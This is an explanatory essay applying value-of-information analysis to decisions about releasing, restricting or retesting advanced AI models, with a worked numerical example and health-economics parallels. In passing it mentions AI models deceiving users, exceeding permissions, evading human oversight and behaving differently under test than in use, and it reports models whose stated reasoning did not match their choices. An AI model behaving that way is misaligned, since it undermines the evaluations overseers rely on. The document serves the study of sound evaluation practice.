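# When another evaluation is worth doing before an AI model is released or restricted

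## The choice between releasing, restricting and testing again

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer, a government body or an outside group runs on an AI model to find out what it can do or how it tends to behave. Developers of the most advanced models run many tests before a release, because a model that can help a chemist or a programmer may also help someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a computer network. Testing takes time and money and rarely removes all doubt, so at some point somebody has to stop testing and decide whether to release or restrict the model.

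Value-of-information analysis, a part of decision theory, is a method for judging when another test is worth doing. A decision-maker using it compares the expense of running the test and the drawbacks of waiting for the result with the chance of a better decision. Statisticians and economists developed the method in the mid-twentieth century for ordinary business questions, such as how many items to sample from a batch of goods before accepting it, and doctors and engineers have since adopted it.

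### The options and who chooses among them

A developer with a finished model can release it, restrict it, or test it again before doing either. Releasing means making the model generally available, as a product or as a file to download. Restricting means withholding it, or limiting access so tightly that most of its benefits and harms do not occur. Testing again means holding the model back while running another evaluation, then using the result to choose between release and restriction. This delay has drawbacks of its own.

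European rules include much the same options. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers these models, allows a developer that has signed up to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, the developer has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and carry out another round of risk assessment. The code therefore combines restriction with retesting. A developer that adds safeguards faces the same three options for the changed model, with a lower probability of danger if the safeguards work.

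The developer usually makes the decision, but a regulator can sometimes overrule it. *Article 93* of the AI Act (European Commission text) allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that this power took effect on 2 August 2026, along with powers to evaluate a model before its release and to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

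Outside evaluators have an advisory role. The European code asks developers to report whether and how these evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed, but it leaves that decision to the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. However, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A regulator or member of the public who relies on such an assessment has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

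### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including harmful things, when testers push it to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which having a capability means that a system would reliably succeed if it "tried". A poor score is therefore evidence of inability only if the testers made a serious effort to get a good one. The European code calls this effort elicitation.

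A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when left to act, such as whether it deceives users or exceeds its permissions. The tester wants to see the model's ordinary behaviour, in situations close enough to real use for the results to apply there.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a Meta model built for computer code, includes tests of both capability and propensity. To measure capability, the testers asked the model hard questions about virology and dangerous pathogens, to find out how much it knows that could be used or misused. The model did about as well as human experts, who scored 22% on one set of questions and 31% on another. To measure propensity, the testers checked the model's honesty by looking for answers that contradict what it has learned and could have reported correctly.

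*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) attributes risk to sufficient capability combined with certain propensities, or tendencies to behave in particular ways. It also notes that more of a capability never hurts performance on a task, while a propensity can be too weak or too strong. In its example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payout, $15, and a model can miss it by being too timid or too reckless. Combining measures of capability and propensity predicted models' behaviour better than using either alone. The traits measured were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the result is only indirect evidence about deception or power-seeking.

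The European code requires developers to define their risk levels in terms of capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks or in evading human oversight, and allows them to add propensities. That makes some sense for misuse, since a person with bad intentions supplies the motive and needs only the model's skill. It fits less well when the concern is what a model would do unprompted.

### When a result is worth having

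Knowing more seems obviously better than knowing less, but it took some time for anyone to show why. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes asked whether a probability based on more knowledge is a better guide to action than an equal probability based on less, and called the question "highly perplexing". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the answers that followed.

In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out the value of learning more before acting, in two manuscript pages that he never published. Skyrms describes them in *The Value of Knowledge*. Ramsey considered a person who must act without knowing whether some proposition is true, and drew a curve showing how well that person can expect to do by choosing the best act at each probability of the proposition. The curve dips in the middle, where the person is most unsure what to do, and rises towards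 certainty at either end. Learning something moves the person to a different point on the curve. The average height of the points the person might move to is greater than the height of the starting point, and the difference is the expected gain from learning.

Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who had read other work of Ramsey's, published a related argument in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved a version of the theorem in 1954. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, of Harvard, then turned it into a practical method. Their book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) aimed to apply the theory to the economics of typical sampling problems, and it treats the value of sample information as a quantity to calculate. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard named the subject in an article, *Information Value Theory*. Howard objected that the information theory of the day dealt only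 with probabilities and left out what was at stake. He asked, for example, how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid.

The best-known proof is in a three-page note of 1967 by the statistician I. J. Good, who acknowledged Raiffa and Schlaifer's influence. Good wrote in terms of gains. The argument is the same for losses, which suit release decisions better. For each act *a* and each possible test result *k*, let g(*a*, *k*) be the part of the act's expected loss that comes from cases in which the test gives result *k*. Someone who decides now must choose one act for all cases, and so can do no better than

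smallest over *a* of [ sum over *k* of g(*a*, *k*) ].

Someone who sees the result first can choose the best act for each result separately, and can expect to lose

sum over *k* of [ smallest over *a* of g(*a*, *k*) ].

The expected value of deciding after seeing the test result is at least as high as that of deciding without it, because a person who has seen the result can still do what they would have done anyway. The two values are equal when the same act is best whatever the result. The test then makes no difference to the decision, so its expected value is zero.

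The central idea of value-of-information analysis is that a test has value for a decision only if at least one of its possible results would lead to a different act. Ramsey's version seems less strict, because it gives any relevant evidence some value. Ramsey let the act vary continuously, so any change in probability shifts the best act a little. Release decisions usually have fewer options. A developer choosing between release and restriction can learn a good deal about a model and still have no reason to act differently.

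The proof holds only under certain conditions, which Skyrms sets out. Observation must be free or nearly free, and it must not change the thing observed, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The decision-maker must also expect to draw the right conclusion from the result and act on it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds this last condition into its definition of a signal's value, which is the reduction in expected loss if someone used the signal optimally. If a company would keep to a fixed launch date whatever the result, a further test adds nothing to its decision, however good the test is.

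### A worked example

The following example is used again in later sections. The example and its numbers are invented, and the numbers were chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a developer has a model that is either safe or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that general release would lead to serious harm. Based on the evidence so far, the developer puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 10%. This is the prior, the probability before the next test result. Releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Restricting a safe one would cause a loss of 50 units, because people would go without its benefits. The units could be money or anything else that puts both losses on the same scale.

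The example counts the loss from each decision relative to the best act available, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call opportunity loss, so a correct decision has zero loss. This includes restricting a dangerous model, which deprives users of some benefit but is still the best act available.

One can compare the two acts by their expected losses. An act's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. It is the average loss over many decisions of the same kind.

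| Act | Loss if dangerous | Loss if safe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1,000 | 0 | 10% × 1,000 = 100 |
| Restrict now | 0 | 50 | 90% × 50 = 45 |

Without more evidence, the developer should restrict the model, even though it is probably safe. The restriction will be unnecessary nine times in ten, but the harm from releasing an unsafe model in the tenth case would outweigh the benefits of releasing a safe one in the other nine.

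How low would the probability of danger have to be for release to make sense? Call it *p*. Releasing has an expected loss of 1,000*p* and restricting one of 50(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

1,000*p* = 50(1 − *p*), so 1,050*p* = 50, and *p* = 50/1,050, or about 4.8%.

This is the action threshold. The developer should restrict the model above it and release the model below it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, here 20 to 1, so doubling both would not change it.

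The threshold depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose only 300 of the 1,000 units would fall on the developer, in lawsuits and lost business, and the rest on the public. A developer that counted only its own losses would have a threshold of 50/350, or about 14%, so it would release the model at a 10% probability of danger, while a regulator counting everyone's losses would restrict it. They could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about what to do. More testing would bring them to agree only if it moved the probability below the regulator's threshold or above the developer's.

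A further test would either flag the model as dangerous or clear it. The test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe models that it clears. Suppose the sensitivity is 80%, the specificity is 90%, and 100 of every 1,000 models like this one are dangerous. Among 1,000 such models, the test flags 80 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 90 safe ones, so 80 of the 170 flagged models are dangerous, or 47%. It clears 810 safe models and misses 20 dangerous ones, so 20 of the 830 cleared models are dangerous, or 2.4%. These two percentages are posteriors, the probabilities of danger after each result.

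The likelihood ratio gives the same answers with less arithmetic. It is how many times more probable a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. For a flag it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. For a clear result it is 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. The developer starts at odds of 1 to 9, and a flag changes them to 8 to 9, which is the same 47% probability as before.

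The developer's decision would depend on the result of this test. A flag leaves the restriction in place, but a clear result lowers the probability of danger to 2.4%, which is below the threshold, so the developer should then release the model.

A weaker test might have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. A flag would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 25%, and a clear result would lower it to 5.3%. Both figures are above 4.8%, so the developer should restrict either way. Although the test is informative, it has no value for this decision, even if it is free. A clear result would need a likelihood ratio below 0.45 to change the decision, and here the ratio is 0.5.

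The developer is already restricting the model, so only a reassuring result could change its decision. With a prior of 2%, the developer would instead release the model without further evidence, and only a flag could stop the release. The weaker test would then be good enough, because a flag from it would raise the probability of danger from 2% to 5.8%, just over the threshold.

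## What certainty would be worth, and what one particular test is worth

A perfect test is the easiest to value, though no test of an AI model is perfect. Suppose the developer in the example could find out for certain, before deciding, whether its model is dangerous. It would restrict a dangerous model and release a safe one, and lose nothing either way. Without that knowledge, its best choice is to restrict the model, which has an expected loss of 45 units. Certainty is therefore worth 45 units, and the developer should give up no more than that to get it.

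Decision theorists call this amount the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. *Value of Information* (2017), a paper on statistical models for health policy, defines it as the difference between two expected losses:

EVPI = smallest over *a* of [ E L(*a*) ] − E [ smallest over *a* of L(*a*) ].

L(*a*) is the loss from act *a*, which depends on whether the model is dangerous, and E is the average over both possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The decision-maker chooses an act before learning whether the model is dangerous in the first term, and after learning it in the second. For the example, the formula gives 45 − 0. The second term is 0 only because the example measures every loss against the best act available.

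The same calculation works with gains. Richard de Neufville's *Information Gathering as a Strategy*, lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies it to deciding whether to take a raincoat when the chance of rain is 40%. Taking the coat is worth 5 if it rains and −2 if it stays dry. Leaving it is worth −10 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. Taking the coat is the better choice, with an average value of 0.8. Someone with a perfect forecast would take the coat only on wet days and average 4.4, so the forecast is worth the difference, 3.6.

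EVPI is the chance that the act someone would choose now is a mistake, multiplied by the loss from that mistake, so it can be small even when they are very unsure. If the probability of danger were 50%, the developer would be as unsure as possible about whether its model was dangerous, but it would still restrict without hesitation, and EVPI would be only 25. ISPOR's *Value of Information Analysis*, an explainer from the professional society for health economics, illustrates this with two imaginary drug comparisons. The estimates are equally scattered in both, but in one they leave real doubt about which drug to pay for, while in the other they all favour the same drug, so more research could not change the choice.

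### Certainty as a first screen

No test can be worth more than certainty, so if another evaluation would cost the developer 60 units, counting the delay, the developer can reject it without asking how good it is. This check requires only the prior and the two losses, which the developer has already had to think about. Health economists often work in this order. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, a comparison of treatments for pituitary tumours, calculated the expected value of perfect information first. Its plan was to value particular kinds of research only if that result suggested that more study could be worthwhile.

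De Neufville goes further and would reject any test that costs more than half of EVPI, because real tests are not close to perfect. In the example, that limit is 22.5 units. He bases the fraction on experience comparing a few calculations with their results. In a lecture, he asks whether he can document the rule, answers "No", and adds that someone else might prefer 75%. He means the rule as a quick check on whether a proposal deserves detailed analysis.

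### The value of settling one uncertainty

An evaluation usually addresses one of several things the developer does not know. Health economists use the term "expected value of partial perfect information" (partial EVPI) for the expected gain from learning one of them exactly while the others stay uncertain. No test that bears only on that unknown can be worth more than this.

Suppose the model is dangerous only if it has both a certain harmful capability and a propensity to use it unprompted. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it has the capability and a 50% chance that it has the propensity, and that the two are independent. This gives the same 10% prior as before.

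If the developer could settle the capability question, there is an 80% chance it would learn that the capability is missing and release the model at no loss. There is a 20% chance it would learn that the capability is present, which would put the probability of danger at 50%, and it would restrict the model at an expected loss of 25. The average loss is 20% × 25 = 5, so the answer is worth 45 − 5 = 40 units.

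If the developer could settle the propensity question instead, half the time it would release the model at no loss. The other half of the time, the probability of danger would be 20%, and restricting the model would have an expected loss of 40. The average expected loss is 20, so this answer is worth 25 units.

Therefore, no capability evaluation can be worth more than 40 units here, and no propensity evaluation more than 25. These figures add up to 65, which is more than certainty about everything is worth. The two values overlap because either answer alone can clear the model. A developer that had already settled the capability question would gain only 5 more units, on average, from settling the propensity question, so valuing the evaluations one by one and adding up the results would overstate what the set is worth.

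ISPOR's explainer applies the same measure to a budget. In its example, perfect information about a treatment is worth $2 million over five years, and perfect information about patients' survival alone is worth $1.5 million. A study that measured only survival would have to cost less than $1.5 million to be worth considering.

### The value of one imperfect test

The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the expected gain from seeing the result of one particular test before deciding. The name comes from statistics, where the test is usually a sample of people or goods. The calculation has five steps:

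1. List the results that the test could give, with the probability of each.
2. Update the probability of danger on each result.
3. Find the act with the smallest expected loss after each result.
4. Average those smallest losses, weighting each by the probability of its result.
5. Subtract the average from the expected loss of the best act without the test.

In symbols, with *k* for the result,

EVSI = smallest over *a* of [ E L(*a*) ] − sum over *k* of P(*k*) × smallest over *a* of [ E L(*a*) given *k* ].

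Take the test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Those rates are assumptions here, and estimating them for a real evaluation is a separate problem. The first three steps give this table:

| Result | Probability of the result | Probability of danger after it | Expected loss if released | Expected loss if restricted | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 17% | 47% | 471 | 26.5 | Restrict |
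| Clear | 83% | 2.4% | 24.1 | 48.8 | Release |

The average of the smallest losses is 17% × 26.5 + 83% × 24.1, or 24.5. The best act without the test has an expected loss of 45, so EVSI is 45 − 24.5 = 20.5 units. The developer should be willing to spend up to that much on the test, including the expected loss from waiting for it.

Without the test, the developer would restrict all of 1,000 models like this one. With it, the developer releases 810 safe models, avoiding a loss of 50 units each, or 40,500 in total. It also releases the 20 dangerous models that the test missed, losing 1,000 units each, or 20,000 in total. The net gain is 20,500 units, or 20.5 per model. Testing therefore leads a developer that would otherwise restrict to release more dangerous models, but on the stated losses it is still worthwhile because the benefits of the safe releases are about twice as large as the harm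 from the dangerous ones. Anyone who put the loss from a dangerous release above 2,025 units would find the test worthless, because they would restrict the model even after a clear result. With a prior of 2%, the developer would release the model without a test, so testing prevents some dangerous releases but causes some needless restrictions.

The calculation assumes that somebody knows in advance what they would do after each result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it, and to ask whether the result will settle the decision alone or go to experts who weigh it with other evidence. If experts may override a clear result, both its effect on the decision and EVSI are smaller than the table suggests.

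The share of EVPI that a test captures varies widely. In the running example, it is 20.5 out of 45, or 46%. For de Neufville's raincoat wearer, a forecast that is right 70% of the time captures about a fifth. Larger studies can capture much more. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections*, which compares drug treatments for elderly stroke patients, puts EVPI at 8,959 euros per person. The EVSI of a further trial ranges from 1,697 to 7,549 euros depending on its size, or 19% to 84% of EVPI. In the running example, an AI evaluation with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% would also reach 84%, with an EVSI of 37.75. A developer following the half-of-EVPI rule would reject that evaluation at a cost of 30 units, even though it is worth more than that. The developer would also accept the weaker test at a cost of 22, although that test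 is worth only 20.5. The rule is a reasonable guess when nobody knows how good a test is, but otherwise it is much better to calculate the EVSI.

### The testing band

The value of a test depends heavily on what the developer believes beforehand. Each test has a range of priors, called the testing band, within which its result could change the decision. Outside that range, the test has no value for that decision.

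Both ends of the band follow from the action threshold and the likelihood ratios. The threshold of 4.8% corresponds to odds of 1 to 20. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by 8, so it can raise them to the threshold only if they start at 1 to 160 or higher, which is a prior of 1/161, or about 0.6%. A clear result multiplies the odds by 2/9, so it can lower them to the threshold only if they start at 9 to 40 or lower, which is a prior of 9/49, or about 18.4%.

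De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give general formulas for the two ends. With *D* for the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *S* for the loss from restricting a safe one, they become:

lower end = (1 − specificity) × *S* / [ (1 − specificity) × *S* + sensitivity × *D* ]

upper end = specificity × *S* / [ specificity × *S* + (1 − sensitivity) × *D* ].

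For the example, these are 5/805 and 45/245, the same 0.6% and 18.4%. The next table shows how the test's value changes across the band and beyond it.

| Prior probability of danger | Best act without the test | EVPI | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | 5 | 0 |
| 1% | Release | 10 | 3.1 |
| 2% | Release | 20 | 11.1 |
| 4.8% (the action threshold) | Either | 47.6 | 33.3 |
| 10% | Restrict | 45 | 20.5 |
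| 15% | Restrict | 42.5 | 8.3 |
| 25% | Restrict | 37.5 | 0 |

EVSI rises linearly from the lower end of the band to the action threshold, then falls linearly to the upper end. It peaks at the threshold because the developer has no reason to prefer either act there, and so loses nothing by following the test. At that point EVSI equals EVPI multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which here is 47.6 × 0.7 = 33.3.

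As the prior increases, the value of the test rises to its peak much more steeply than it falls afterwards. The value increases more than tenfold between a prior of 1% and one of 4.8%, a difference that few people could defend from the evidence on a new model. An error in the prior matters less in the upper half of the band.

At a prior of 25%, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is still 37.5 units, but this test has no value because the developer would restrict the model whatever the result. Even if the test finds no danger, the probability that the model is dangerous only falls to 6.9%, which is too high for release. A test would have to miss fewer dangerous models to be worth running.

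How often a test is right doesn't show how much it is worth. At a prior of 10%, a test with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99% is right 94% of the time, compared with 89% for the test in the example. But a clear result from it still leaves a 5.3% probability of danger, just above the threshold, so the developer should restrict the model whatever the result. This test is therefore worth nothing, while the one in the example is worth 20.5 units. It is right more often because it classifies nearly all the safe models correctly, and they are nine-tenths of the total, but it misses half of the dangerous ones.

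Doctors have used the same idea for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing threshold", should treat without testing above the "test-treatment threshold", and should test only between the two. Treating a patient corresponds to restricting a model, since both protect against a danger that may be present and impose a burden if it is absent. Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for the risk of the test itself, which narrows the range. If the test in the example carried a loss of 10 units, its range would narrow to priors between about 1.9% and 14.3%.

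The whole band depends on the action threshold, and medical experience also shows that doctors' thresholds can be far from the calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed five studies of when doctors treat suspected tuberculosis. Calculations from the harms of the disease and the drugs put the threshold at around 2–3% for one common form, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. The doctors may have minded harm from unnecessary treatment more than harm from untreated disease, or the calculations may leave out things that matter in a clinic, such as scarce resources. Either way, doctors with such different thresholds will disagree about which patients to test.

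The threshold may also change with the prior. *The threshold model revisited* extends Pauker and Kassirer's model to cases where the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are linked. A similar link is plausible for AI, since a more capable model is probably both more likely to be dangerous and more useful if safe. The running example ignores this link by holding the two losses fixed.

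AI models asked to make this kind of decision do not follow the arithmetic closely either. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, put four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in charge of imaginary deployments. Each could inspect some safety evidence first, usually for a fee, or deploy without it. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150 and cancelling earned nothing. If every problem led to a failure, inspecting would be worth 15 points more than deploying without it when the chance of a problem was 10%, and 105 points more when it was 70%. Raising the chance from 10% to 70% made the models at most 21 percentage points more likely to inspect. They responded much more to how serious the problem might be. The model o3 inspected in 15% of cases when the problem was negligible and 89% when it was severe. Part of that difference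 is sensible, since a negligible problem might not cause a failure. But in nearly all of their explanations for inspecting, the models cited expected value, in which probability should count as much as severity.

### Repair as a fourth act

The analysis so far assumes that a flagged model must stay restricted. In practice, a developer can often repair the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests or by adding a filter, and then release it. Repair is a fourth option, alongside releasing, restricting and testing again, and it can increase the value of a test or reduce it to zero.

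Suppose that a fix always works and has a loss of 20 units, so releasing a repaired model has a total loss of 20 whether or not it was dangerous to begin with. Suppose also that the developer can make the fix only after the test has shown what is wrong. After a clear result, the developer releases the model as before. After a flag, restriction would have an expected loss of 26.5, so the developer now repairs the model instead. The expected loss with the test is 83% × 24.1 + 17% × 20, or 23.4, and EVSI rises from 20.5 to 21.6. The gain is small because a flag comes up only 17% of the time, and repair is then only 6.5 units better than restriction.

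Now suppose the same fix works without the test. A filter that blocks a whole category of requests might be like this, since nobody has to know which of the requests the model would have answered. Before testing, the developer's best choice is then to repair at once, at a loss of 20. It would still repair after a flag. It would also repair after a clear result, because releasing the model unrepaired would then have an expected loss of 24.1. The test can't change the decision, so EVSI is zero. Certainty would still be worth 20 units, and a better test could provide some of that value. If the sensitivity were 90% instead of 80%, the developer could skip the repair after a clear result, and EVSI would be 6.4.

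These calculations treat a dangerous model that has been repaired as no better than one that has been restricted, apart from the cost of the fix. In reality, people would be able to use the repaired model. Valuing that use at 50 units would raise EVSI to 25.6 when the fix depends on the test and leave it at zero when it does not.

Two evaluations with identical error rates can therefore have different values. The developer can use a score to decide whether to restrict the model, but if the evaluation also records which requests got through, and how, engineers can use that record to fix the problem. The record adds value only if they could not have made the same repair without it.

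The assumption that the fix always works matters a good deal. If it failed on one dangerous model in ten, a flagged model would still have a 4.7% probability of being dangerous after the repair. Releasing it without another check would add 47 units of expected loss, enough to make restriction the better choice. This is a reason to test again after the repair, when the probability of danger is close to the action threshold and a test is worth the most. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers need test results from both before and after they add safeguards. If a model shows dangerous capabilities before safeguards are added but consistently refuses dangerous requests afterwards, it may be safe to offer through the developer's own servers, with suitable restrictions. If it still complies with those requests, the developer needs stronger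 safeguards before any release. A model that never had the capabilities may be safe to release even if it complies, although the paper cautions that testers cannot always draw out everything a model can do.

### How health economics uses these measures

Health services face a choice similar to an AI developer's. They can pay for a new treatment now, refuse it, or wait for another trial. Much of the modern practice goes back to Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* describes that article's argument and the work that followed. Claxton argued that a health service should decide whether to adopt a treatment by its expected costs and benefits on present evidence, not by the usual test of statistical significance. The service should then ask separately whether more evidence would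 be worth its cost and what kind of study would supply it.

In the running example, too, restricting the model after a flag is right, even though a 47% probability that it is dangerous would not meet any ordinary standard of proof.

Claxton's approach entered official guidance in 2008, when NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, recommended value-of-information analysis in its methods guide. The 2013 edition drew on York's research to set out when NICE would approve a treatment "only in research", meaning for patients in a study. The York group had found that it can be right to hold back a treatment that looks worthwhile on present evidence, for example when widespread use would make it hard to run the study that could settle the question, or when adoption commits money that the service could not get back.

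In 2020 an ISPOR task force published two reports on good practice. *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) is for people who decide whether to adopt treatments or fund research. *Value of information analytical methods* (Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg, 2020) covers ways to compute EVPI, partial EVPI, EVSI and the expected net benefit of sampling, which is EVSI minus the cost of the study. Since 2024 the Dutch National Health Care Institute has required EVPI and partial EVPI in the economic evaluations it reviews. According to ISPOR's explainer, it was the first agency of its kind to require such analysis.

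Health economists usually work out these values per patient, then multiply by the number of patients the decision will affect while the treatment remains in use. The release example doesn't need this step because its losses of 1,000 and 50 units already cover everyone. The step matters when comparing models, because if losses grow with the number of users, the same evaluation, with the same error rates, is worth far more for a model that will have a hundred million users than for one that will have a thousand.

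Practice has been less consistent than the guidance. *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations* (Thorn, Coast and Andronis, 2015) examined 86 studies published up to 2010 that had calculated EVPI for a health care decision. Sixty-six leaned towards further research, mostly because EVPI was large. Only seven had also calculated EVSI, and few gave a figure for the cost of the research. Studies were more likely than not to favour research when EVPI exceeded about £1.5 million, but there was no agreed cut-off. One team recommended more research when EVPI was £10.7 million, while another did not when it was £10.76 million.

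Thorn and colleagues point out that a high EVPI is necessary for research to be worthwhile but not sufficient, because EVPI measures the expected loss from uncertainty, not whether any feasible study would reduce it. Developers could easily make the mistake of treating a high EVPI as sufficient with AI models. The stakes of a release are large, so EVPI will often be large too, and someone can always cite it to argue for one more evaluation. That argument is incomplete until they name the evaluation and estimate what it could change.

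### Validating a clinical prediction model

The closest worked parallel to testing an AI model is validating a clinical prediction model, which estimates a patient's probability of some event from facts such as age and blood pressure. Before doctors rely on such a model in a new population, they should compare its predictions with what happens to a sample of patients there. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, worked out how much a validation study of a given size is worth.

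They compared three policies: treat nobody, treat everybody, or treat only patients whose predicted risk exceeds a chosen level. They scored each policy by its net benefit, which is the share of all patients it treats rightly minus a weighted share it treats needlessly. The weight comes from the risk level at which a doctor would start treatment. A doctor who treats at a risk of 10% accepts nine needless treatments for each useful one, so a needless treatment counts one-ninth as much. This reverses the reasoning behind the action threshold by inferring the ratio of losses from the threshold.

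The case study used a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Sadatsafavi and colleagues fitted it to 17,796 patients from outside the United States, then supposed that a researcher had checked it on only 500 American patients, 43 of whom had died. If patients were treated when their predicted risk was at least 2%, 41 of the 43 who died would have met the threshold, but only 147 of the 457 who survived would have fallen below it.

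With only 500 patients, the model's true sensitivity and specificity are uncertain, and so is the death rate. A simulation therefore draws one possible set of true values from the range that the existing data allow. It generates the data that a new study of, say, 1,000 patients would produce if those values were true, and combines them with the existing data. It then selects the policy that looks best on the combined data and records that policy's net benefit under the true values. The EVSI is the average net benefit over a million repetitions, minus that of the best policy on present evidence. These are the five steps used above for the AI test, with many possible results instead of two.

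For doctors who treat at a risk of 5% or 10%, EVPI was zero. Data from 500 patients left the model's performance uncertain, but not enough to put the choice of policy in doubt, so further validation would not have improved that choice. At a risk of 2%, EVPI was 0.00125 per patient. Across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that amounts to correctly identifying about 1,000 more of the patients who will die. A study of 1,000 patients would capture about 800 of those, and going beyond 4,000 patients would add little.

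Both findings are useful for AI testing. A few hundred well-chosen trials may be enough to make a release decision, even if the exact failure rate remains unknown, and the first part of a larger evaluation may provide most of its value. The point at which more trials add little depends on the case, and the heart-attack data can't be used to set it for AI models.

A follow-up, *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025), considers cases where nobody will use a prediction model without a validation study, however good the model looks on present evidence. The value of the study then depends on what it is compared with. For the AI developer with a prior of 2%, which would release the model without a test if it could, the test is worth 11.1 units. If a rule forbids the release of untested models, the alternative to testing is restriction,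 with an expected loss of 49, and the test appears to be worth 40.1. The extra 29 units are the value of permission to release, which the regulator could provide by changing the rule. A developer lobbying for a mandatory test, or a company selling one, has an interest in quoting the larger figure.

The parallel with medicine is weaker in one respect, because there is no record of past AI models that turned out to be dangerous or safe. Sadatsafavi and colleagues could compare predictions with deaths, and had enough deaths to estimate how often the prediction model was wrong. They also considered only the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients, and left aside whether those patients resembled the ones on whom doctors would use the model. An AI model may behave differently in a test than in use, so for an AI evaluation this second uncertainty could easily be the larger one, and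 running more trials of the same kind would not reduce it.

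## Estimating how well an evaluation separates dangerous models from safe ones

The running example assumed that its test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Evaluators rarely know either figure for a test of an AI model, and the value of the test depends heavily on both. With a prior of 10%, EVSI in the example is

45 × specificity − 100 × (1 − sensitivity),

or zero if that is negative. A percentage point of sensitivity is therefore worth 1 unit, and a percentage point of specificity 0.45. If the specificity is 90%, the test is worth 20.5 units at a sensitivity of 80% and nothing at 59.5%. Suppose the developer had tried the test on ten models that it knew to be dangerous, and the test flagged eight. The usual 95% interval for the true sensitivity would run from 44% to 97%, so the test could be worthless or close to perfect.

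A rough estimate of sensitivity is usable because only the average matters for a single decision. If the sensitivity is equally likely to be 80% or 55%, the chance of missing a dangerous model is 32.5%, and EVSI is 8 units. If the developer could find out beforehand which figure was right, it would run the test only if the sensitivity was 80%, and the expected value would be half of 20.5, or 10.25. Learning the sensitivity beforehand is therefore worth 2.25 units for this decision, and more if the developer will use the same test on later models.

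### Detection rates in theory

In an early attempt to model the problem, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, placed dangers on a single scale of severity and gave each level a detection rate, r. Testers take the most severe danger they detect as their estimate of how dangerous the model is. If the model's true level is *y* and the threshold for concern is *y*\*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

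exp( − integral of r from *y*\* to *y* ).

In one illustration, the scale runs to 10 and the threshold is 5. The detection rate is 0.5 per unit up to level 6 and only 0.1 above it, which might happen if nobody had the resources to build tests for the worst dangers. The chance of missing a model at level 10 is then exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or 41%. It would be 8% if the rate stayed at 0.5 up to level 10.

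For simplicity, the calculation leaves out false alarms, where the tests flag a safe model. If the tests have a 41% chance of missing a dangerous model, a clear result has a likelihood ratio of 0.41, just below the 0.45 threshold for changing the decision in the running example. If the tests also flagged one safe model in ten, the ratio would rise to slightly above 0.45. A clear result would then no longer change the decision, so the tests would be worth nothing.

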